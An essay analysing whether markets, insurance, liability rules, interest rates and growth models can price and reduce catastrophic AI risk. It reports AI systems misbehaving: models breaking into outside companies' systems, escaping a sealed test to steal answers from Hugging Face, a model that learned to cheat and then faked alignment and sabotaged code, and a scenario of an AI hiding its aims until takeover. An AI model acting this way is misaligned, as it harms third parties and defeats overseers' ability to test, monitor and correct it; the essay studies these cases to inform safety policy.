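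That essay criticizes AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander helped write. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until "it looks like alignment was solved", and later kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker ridicules the forecast, and its date does look poor, since its writers' most likely year was 2027. But the engineering argument of 2018 does not answer the scenario, because the AI it describes passes its tests. Step-by-step testing is convincing for bridges and aircraft because their performance does not depend on whether they are being tested.

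Neither side has shown how much a fix for a weak system will help with a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion follows if the first failure of a sufficiently powerful system is final and earlier lessons do not carry over. The incidents of 2026 were serious but not final, so developers evidently still have more than one try at the present level of ability. The fall from 80% to 30% suggests that some of the lessons from these incidents carry over from one model to the next. The incidents also showed that pre-release testing can miss a severe fault even when the developer is looking for faults of that general kind.

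### What commercial feedback can be expected to remove

Ordinary commercial feedback should fix a fault when the customer notices it, dislikes it and is the one harmed, and when the developer can check that the fix worked. Blatant flattery, many invented facts and most code that fails to run meet these conditions. Mild flattery does not, because the customer enjoys it, and neither do break-ins during tests, because they harm outsiders.

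A developer can also satisfy its customers without removing the underlying fault. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its training and attempt sabotage, including of the code for the study itself. After standard safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. People who used such a model only for conversation would have been content with it. The researchers found remedies by looking for the fault in places where no customer had complained.

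Some faults are unknown to everyone when a model is released. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, an ability that could let a model keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. No test for this ability existed when the model came out, so customers could hardly have demanded an improvement, and a rival with a more transparent model could not have advertised the difference.

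Businesses that let AI agents work unsupervised have a strong interest in agents that don't break into other companies' systems, and they could take Anthropic's findings into account once it had published them. Commercial pressure can therefore help correct a hidden fault after someone else has uncovered it. Uncovering it takes researchers with access to the records, a measure that training has not already optimised against, and a company willing to publish bad news about its own product. The fault also has to be uncovered while people can still retrain or withdraw the model.

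## Insurance, liability and the missing price of AI catastrophe

The companies that Claude models broke into in 2026 had no subscriptions to cancel, but in principle they could sue. Liability law makes people pay for harm they cause, and insurance turns the risk of that payment into an annual premium, charged before any harm occurs. If insurers could calculate that premium for AI, developers would have the price signal that Simon's loop requires.

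### How insurance puts a price on danger

Suppose a factory is worth $10 million and has a 1% chance of burning down in any year. An insurer has to charge at least $100,000 a year to cover the expected loss. If sprinklers cut the chance to 0.25%, the insurer can charge as little as $25,000, and the owner saves up to $75,000 a year by installing them. Like Hayek's can-maker, the owner can respond sensibly without understanding the cause of the problem.

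Insurers have also set safety standards. In 1866, when steam boilers often exploded, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. American fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. States and cities usually adopt its model codes, and insurers take account of how strictly each community enforces them. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927. Compulsion matters because a driver with no savings has little to lose in court and might otherwise ignore the danger to other people. Car insurers later funded the institute whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades.

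To set a premium, an insurer needs records of past losses, enough money to cover the largest possible loss, and losses that are largely independent of one another. If it sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance each year of a $1 million claim, it expects 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will almost always be between 70 and 130 of them, so $130 million is enough to pay them. But if all 10,000 customers use the same AI model and one fault would harm them all, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion.

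### The retreat of 2026

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage from ordinary business policies, and that regulators approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could cancel the cover. The study recommends that governments license independent auditors of AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed this idea, paid for the research.

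The number of requests overstates how many insurers reached this judgement independently. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings, and that many seem to have relied on standard wording from the same advisory body. AIG obtained permission but says it has no current plans to use it.

Insurers commonly judge a new risk by nine criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI. By its ratings, which it calls subjective, the technology violated three outright: the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the gap between what the insurer and the customer know. CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss in one passage, and says in one place that five other criteria are under strain and in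 another that six are.

Insurers struggle to estimate the average loss from AI because losses vary so widely. Air Canada lost 812 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer false information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Insurers also cannot easily check which models a customer uses or how carefully the customer uses them. Customers with the riskiest systems are therefore the most eager to buy cover, and those who have it may become careless.

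Some specialist insurers cover AI, but only up to about $25–50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic's copyright settlement cost. These limits are for lawsuits that companies already face, and are far below the cost of a catastrophe.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they think a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, observes that when other insurers exclude AI risks, they create openings for specialist insurers. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and it priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth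 of coverage, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms.

### Who feels the withdrawal

Refusing cover is a price signal of a kind, since it makes the customer bear the whole risk. But the customer learns much less from a refusal than from a premium. The factory owner could see from the premium what sprinklers were worth, whereas a broad exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies. A refusal also reflects uncertainty as much as danger. An insurer may refuse to cover a harmless chatbot because the insurer cannot distinguish it from a harmful one.

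When AI causes harm, most of the cost falls on the companies using it. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. If a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a model and a fault in it causes $20 million of harm to patients, the hospital could recover at most 1% of that from the developer. Developers do protect customers against some copyright claims. The limit does not bind outsiders, so an injured patient might still sue the developer directly, but would have to show that the developer was legally responsible.

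Customers have limited power to pass the price signal on to developers by refusing to buy risky models, because there are only a few leading developers to choose from. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

Many companies may not notice the signal. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI, thinks many have lost this cover without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). In October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,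 Marsh CEO Says*).

Where insurers have not excluded AI, they often cover it without meaning to. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, wrote with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in ordinary policies that were not designed for them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. If the estimate is even roughly right, most customers pay no extra premium for the risks their agents create and get no discount for using safer ones.

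A few specialists offer something like the sprinkler discount. AIUC insures only AI agents that pass an outside test, which they must repeat every quarter. Munich Re evaluates a model before covering it, and pays out if the model's accuracy drops below an agreed level. These arrangements give developers a financial reason to fix measurable faults, but they are very small. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* calls total premiums for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". It also says nobody has publicly shown how to estimate the frequency and size of a model's losses from its test scores.

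### The most a company can pay

Even perfect liability law would not give a developer the right incentive to prevent the largest disasters, because a company can lose only what it owns. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It had also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing, so in a bankruptcy its suppliers might compete with victims for the money.

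If an accident killed a million people and each life were valued at $10 million, the harm would be $10 trillion, and $131 billion would cover 1.3% of it. If the chance of the accident were one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, but the company's expected payment would be only $131 million. A precaution that removed the danger for $1 billion a year would be well worth it for the world, but it would cost the company far more than it saved in expected payments. Shareholders would also lose the value of the business, but even if the company were worth $1 trillion, that loss would be only a tenth of the harm.

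The amount an AI company can expect to pay for a disaster rises with the damage until it equals the company's assets, then stays there for larger disasters. It drops to zero if everyone dies, because no one would be left to sue. The people who run AI companies would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But the strength of that reason depends on their own estimate of the risk, which no insurer with money at stake has checked.

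In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can consider these warnings when deciding what to pay for the shares, but they too can lose at most what they invested.

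### Charging for near misses

In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, Robin Hanson, who expects competition to keep most AI systems lawful, proposes a way round this limit. He considers an AI that rapidly improves itself, hides its plans and kills everyone. Many things would have to go wrong together for this to happen, so he expects many more near misses, in which an AI tries something similar and fails. Survivors of a near miss can sue the developer. If the damages are high enough, developers will work to prevent near misses, and much of that work should also make the fatal case less likely.

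Courts usually make a driver pay for an accident only if the driver was careless. For unfamiliar dangers, such as dynamite or pet tigers, they apply strict liability, under which the owner pays however careful he was. Hanson would apply strict liability to AI because nobody yet knows how much care is enough. The damages would be:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the amount the developer or owner of the AI owes, and H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum added to the harm, so that even a harmless near miss costs something. F is a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of eight aggravating conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions are that the AI improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, stole property from someone other than its owner, changed greatly in its values, or fought its owners for control of itself, and that the owners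 monitored it negligently.

Suppose M and H are $10 million each, F is 2, and four conditions apply. The damages are ($10 million + $10 million) × 2⁴, or $320 million. With the same M and F, the damages in millions of dollars are:

| Conditions (N) | Harm of $10 million | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 320 | 160 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 2,560 |

Each extra condition doubles the damages a developer owes, so the incidents that come closest to catastrophe cost by far the most. Hanson would also require developers to carry insurance, as Massachusetts did with drivers, to prove that they could pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who usually has little faith in such remedies, replied that if the rule "were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping".

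An incident in July 2026 shows what the rule might change. OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards off. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the test's answers. They took no customer data. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log and $100 million of computing for community defences. It had no contract with OpenAI and little leverage, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute. Suppose a court applying Hanson's rule found that three conditions were met, such as agency, a wide range of tasks and negligent monitoring. With the same M and F, OpenAI would owe about $80 million even if the harm were close to zero.

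The incident also supports Hanson's assumption that near misses come before a catastrophe, as do the break-ins by Claude models and a similar one that Meta disclosed in August. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. AI systems are evidently exceeding their limits before they are able to do catastrophic damage.

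However, Hanson's rule needs near misses that resemble the fatal case, and those may be rare. None of the models in these incidents was trying to take permanent control from people. An AI with that aim might wait until it could succeed, as the AI in the AI 2027 scenario does, and its developer would then never pay for a near miss. Hanson lists deception as an aggravating condition, but that helps only if someone detects it.

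Heavy damages could also make near misses harder to find. Anthropic discovered its first three incidents by searching its own records. A company that expected to pay $320 million for each discovery might search less, much as a model learned to mention fewer shortcuts when Google accidentally penalized its written reasoning. Counting negligent monitoring against the owner offsets this only if a court can tell who failed to look. American pilots, by contrast, file tens of thousands of reports of near misses a year, partly because the reports are anonymous and filing one gives some protection from penalties. CSIS recommends a similar system for AI, with compulsory reporting of severe incidents. Hanson's proposal would probably need such a duty to report, with a penalty for concealment larger than the damages.

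The limit on what a company can pay also applies to near misses. Valued at $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. If near misses were used to charge developers the full cost of extinction, the bill for each would have to be $80 quadrillion divided by the number of near misses expected per extinction. With 1,000 near misses per extinction, each bill would be $80 trillion. A company with $131 billion could pay its bill only if more than 600,000 near misses were expected per extinction. Although the rule could not charge developers the full cost, it could still make them much more careful than they are now.

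A legislature would also have to choose M and F, since no market sets them. The damages would in this respect resemble the American tax on CFCs, which gave manufacturers a reason to act only after governments had recognised the danger.

### A backstop modelled on nuclear power

Private insurers also declined to cover commercial nuclear power on their own, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Under the act as it now stands, each operator carries private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer of coverage after an accident, and the federal government backs both. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modeled on the nuclear system, to make developers pay for safety in advance.

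AIUC's report sketches a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the pool were $20 billion, a disaster that cost $100 billion would exhaust both and leave taxpayers to pay the remaining $79.5 billion. The scheme would therefore compensate victims far better than it would discourage developers from taking extreme risks.

The industry pool could do more for safety. If five developers shared the $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion for a rival's disaster, so it would have a reason to care how the rival tested its models. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's failure could ruin them all, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants.

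Nuclear power is easier to cover this way. The United States has about a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. It may also be hard to agree on what counts as an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define the trigger in advance and to wait for better loss data before starting the scheme.

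The study mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and it treats missing insurance as an obstacle. A slowdown might be welcome for safety reasons, but missing insurance mostly slows hospitals, banks and small businesses that want to use existing models. It does little to slow a developer that can train a more dangerous model with its own money.

### Interest rates as evidence about AI

Simon and Ehrlich let metal prices settle their argument about scarcity. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposes that the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, could help settle the argument about AI risk. People save so that they can spend later, so they have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, and none if they expect to be dead. In either case, it would take a higher rate to persuade them to save.

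A standard formula for this relationship is:

r = ρ + x + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures people's impatience, x is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they grow richer. Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and g is 1%. With no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 5%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 1% but people see an 8% annual chance of extinction, the rate also rises to 11%. A rise in the rate could therefore indicate that people expect a drastic change without showing whether they expect a boom or extinction.

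Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth using inflation-linked government bonds from four countries and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. In an earlier post, they had pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either AI this powerful was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

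Real interest rates have risen since 2020, but AI is hard to identify as the cause. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, estimate that the long-run real rate in the United States has risen by about one percentage point. They added up its movements in the three days around each major AI release. If AI had pushed the rate up, the rate should have risen on those days, but it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Real rates also jumped after the announcement of American tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran (Econbrowser, *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases*, 2026).

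*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bond yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. In a simple model much like the formula above, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

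Faster AI progress is unlikely to make investors expect less growth or less danger, and lower interest rates have other possible explanations. AI profits may go mostly to wealthy people who save a lot, and their savings would push rates down. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that AI-driven growth would make American government debt safer, so investors accept a lower return on it. These explanations make the evidence hard to interpret. Investors seem to react to AI news, but it is much less clear that they are reacting to the risk of a catastrophe.

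The level of real interest rates rules out only extreme expectations. Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* put the real rate investors expected five to ten years ahead at about 2% in May 2026. According to the formula, the rate would be higher if investors expected explosive growth or a 10% annual chance of extinction. But it could easily include a 0.5% annual chance, because nobody can measure people's impatience precisely enough to rule that out. A 0.5% annual chance adds up to about 5% over ten years, which most people would consider an appalling risk.

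### Why nobody collects on extinction

Prices are informative when people who know better can profit by correcting them. A trader who expects a copper shortage buys copper, pushes up its price, and sells when the shortage comes. Simon was able to collect on his bet with Ehrlich because both men were alive to settle it.

A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner. Andrews and Farboodi make the same point about financial assets generally, since investors presumably place no value on payments made after their extinction. A trader who expects extinction could instead bet that long-term bonds will lose value, but this pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to sell. Otherwise, the trader loses money if humanity survives and gains nothing if it dies out.

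Someone sure of extinction could still benefit by borrowing now and spending the money. But most lenders limit loans according to the borrower's income or property, and anyone who thinks extinction is likely, but not certain, risks having to repay the loan. A few thousand such borrowers would not noticeably move interest rates in the market for US government debt, one of the largest in the world.

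Investors who expect very fast growth are better placed to profit from their forecast than those who expect catastrophe, because they would be alive to collect their winnings. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against an imminent economic boom than against an imminent catastrophe.

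## Economic models in which growth pays for safety

No market charges a developer for the risk of extinction, but a society might still choose to buy more safety as it grows richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, models this possibility mathematically. It considers the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss, and concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises this risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

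This is the strongest formal version of the cornucopian argument, but it differs from Simon's loop in that a single planner, not a price, determines how much safety the whole world buys.

### The hazard function

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write it as:

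δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here δ is the hazard rate and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share x of that maximum and give up the remaining 1 − x for safety. This includes money spent on measures such as pandemic detection, and income that people forgo when governments ban a dangerous process. The constant k sets the scale, α measures how fast danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption reduces the danger.

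Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, as in the paper's simulation, and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles too. If they keep their old level of consumption, x is one half, and the hazard is 2 × (1/2)², or half what it was. If they give up 30% of the new maximum, the hazard is 2 × 0.7², or 98% of its old level, and they still consume 40% more than before.

Growth can pay for safety in this way because β is larger than α. If it were not, people could hold the hazard down only by becoming steadily poorer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose both values, rather than measuring them, to give a hazard of about 0.1% a year today and make the curve easy to see.

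### Why risk could rise and then fall

Growth reduces risk in two ways. First, it brings technological solutions sooner, such as vaccines and better ways to detect new diseases. A society that stopped developing technology would keep its existing dangers, including nuclear weapons. If its risk of catastrophe stayed at 0.1% a year, its chance of surviving 1,000 years would be about 37%, and a catastrophe would be almost certain eventually. If more advanced technology is eventually safer, a society that reaches it sooner spends less time in danger.

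The second channel is wealth. It depends on γ, which also appears in the interest-rate formula and measures how quickly extra money loses value as consumption grows. In the simulation γ is 1.5, so each time consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth only about 35% as much as before. Richer people have more to lose by dying, so staying alive does not lose value in this way, and they give up a growing share of their income for safety.

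The result is a Kuznets curve, a pattern economists have also described in pollution, in which the hazard rises and then falls as society grows richer. In the simulation, the hazard climbs from 0.1% a year today to just under 0.2% around 2049 and then declines. Humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from now on is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points. If γ were 1 or less, even the best policy would not reduce the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe would be certain in the end. The paper cites evidence that γ is above 1.

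With these numbers, the hazard eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The planner spends nothing on safety until the peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature "potentially unappealing", and a slight change to the hazard function could remove it.

These timescales suit nuclear weapons better than AI. Aschenbrenner had posted an early draft online, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), and one reader noticed that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years in its graphs. Another replied that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits might never come.

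### Risk per year and risk per step

*AI acceleration*, from the newsletter Faster, please!, applies the first channel to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger.

Suppose the hazard is 1% a year while those steps are under way. The chance of surviving is e^(−hazard × years), which is 82% if the steps take twenty years and 95% if they take five. But if going four times faster also raises the hazard to 4% a year, the chance of surviving the five years is 82% again. Speed helps in the first case because the risk depends on how long people spend at a dangerous stage. In the second case, the risk comes from the steps themselves, however quickly people take them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call these state risk and transition risk, respectively.

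To cover both, they multiply the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Going four times faster then multiplies the yearly hazard by 4^ζ and divides the time by four. If the original hazard is 1% over twenty years, the results are:

| ζ | Yearly hazard at four times the speed | Chance of surviving the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 90% |
| 1 (fixed risk per step) | 4% | 82% |
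| 1.5 | 8% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 45% |

Without any policy response, acceleration reduces risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1. Once the planner is making sacrifices for safety, the threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers. It rises this far because each sacrifice in the model protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment does not, because every laboratory needs its own. The paper acknowledges that its formula exaggerates this advantage. Testing AI models is more like protective equipment, because each new model needs its own tests.

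In the 2025 version, progress can be too fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. The safest speed can then be finite, but it is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

The safest speed of growth depends on how much of the hazard comes from existing technology and how much from new experiments, as an invented example shows. Suppose existing technology adds 1% a year to the hazard and new experiments add 0.25% × s², where s is speed relative to today's, and that the dangerous stage takes twenty years at today's speed. The chance of surviving it is 78% at today's speed, 82% at twice that speed, and 78% again at four times, so doubling the speed is safest. But if existing technology adds only 0.01% a year, the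 safest speed is a fifth of today's, which raises the chance of survival from 95% to 98%.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how dangerous existing technology is compared with what comes next. In the 2020 discussion of Leopold's draft, Trammell guessed that if the current hazard were 1% a century, halting growth would lower it only to about 0.8%, because most of it came from things like existing nuclear stockpiles. A comment in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* makes the opposite case, that stagnation might be better than continued growth if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. However, stagnation avoids the peak only if it is permanent. A society that resumes growth after a pause still has the same steps ahead of it, and gains only if it used the pause to make them safer.

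*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a pause used for safety research. AI models already in use create state risk, and training a stronger one creates what Gan calls step hazard. The scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Alternatively, a developer can first put all its computing power into safety research and then follow the full-speed path. Because computing power quadruples each year, a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow that path, instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research.

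This reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The 8% figure depends on the assumption that safety research is just productive enough to keep the monthly risk under a fixed limit without delaying any stage by more than a year. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A pause in which the developer only served customers would add months of state risk and produce no safety knowledge.

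Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also requires all technology to speed up, so it doesn't cover speeding up AI alone. In one of their examples, safety measures improve only as time passes, while advances in other technology make the world more dangerous. Accelerating only the dangerous technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Faster progress in AI would help in their model if safety methods sped up equally, but the model doesn't guarantee that they would.

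### How much danger growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for growth. He assumes that advanced AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, that each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction, and that spending cannot reduce that chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that the risk in this model comes from each step in technological development, so speed makes no difference to it and the only choice is when to stop.

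Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%. A 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs the equivalent of 6%, so the gamble is worth taking at first. As people grow richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

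| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the gain is only 10%, so people should not use the AI at all. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", but they show that a small change in an unknown risk can reduce the period of rapid growth from forty years to zero.

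In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the technology. With γ at 2, they should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% chance, because consumption can make people only so much better off. If AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones notes that many people would disagree.

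In Jones's models, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, richer people value safety more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see this as a reason to get rich sooner and buy protection, but in Jones's models, if nobody can buy protection, it is a reason to stop growth once people are rich enough.

### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, adds the possibility of paying for protection. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of them, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

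The main calculation assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across ten million runs with varied assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

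These percentages look too high given Jones's own figures. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as one. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also faces a risk of roughly 1% over the next decade, but spends nothing on safety yet.

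The case for heavy spending is stronger if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. At 5%, the same proportional reduction would be worth about $167,000 per person, more than it would cost. Some spending would also be justified at a 1% risk if there were cheaper ways to reduce it. If spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or $8,500 per person, lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the benefit would be worth $10,000 per person.

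### When control is lost before the money is spent

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. In their best scenario, "cornucopia", the AI's goals match human wellbeing perfectly. Machines then replace human work entirely, and the economy grows as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20–30% a year.

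They compare this with scenarios in which the AI is misaligned. It may kill everyone as soon as it takes control, or it may do so later, after it learns something, gains a new ability, or is affected by a chance event that sets off a danger that had been building up unnoticed. People could then enjoy years of extraordinary growth before the killing, so a boom would not show that the danger had passed.

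Growiec and Prettner give several reasons why efforts to make AI safe could fail. People do not know exactly what they value, so developers have to train AI on imperfect substitutes such as reported satisfaction. Training may also fail to instil the intended goals, and an AI's goals may change as it learns. Even a company that wanted to keep people in charge might have to hand its decisions to AI, because rivals that did so would have lower costs. They expect the change to be irreversible once AI controls the important decisions, and like Yudkowsky and Soares, they see no room for trial and error.

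In these scenarios the wealth comes too late to pay for safety. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model can always give up more consumption for safety as the world grows richer. But after an AI takeover, people no longer control the new wealth, so they would have to pay for safety beforehand, out of a much smaller income.

Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. The 2025 version adds that in some cases it would be best not to develop transformative AI at all. This result reverses only if extra consumption can make people better off without limit, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. The finding depends on the scenarios being possible, which the calculation cannot establish.

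### A planner and twenty countries

Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their result is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology. Growth lowers risk in their model largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner. They also assume that the planner trades consumption against safety optimally, even if the planner cares little about the distant future.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to this assumption in the earlier draft. A commenter named Buck quoted the objection in the discussion of leopold's draft in November 2020 and agreed with it. Shulman argued that a planner acting for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear weapons, yet governments have built thousands. Each country gains only a small part of the benefit when it reduces a global risk. Countries also pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, a fear that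 can persist "no matter how high consumption levels are".

To measure the first of these problems in the model, suppose the world consisted of twenty equal countries that each chose their own safety spending and counted only the benefit to their own people. Each would pay the full cost of its spending and receive a twentieth of the gain. With the simulation's numbers, technology would have to be about 7.4 times as advanced as in the planner's world before any country gave up consumption for safety. At 2% growth a year, that would take roughly another century, and by then the hazard would have passed 1% a year. Greater wealth alone would not close this gap, but a treaty could, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs.

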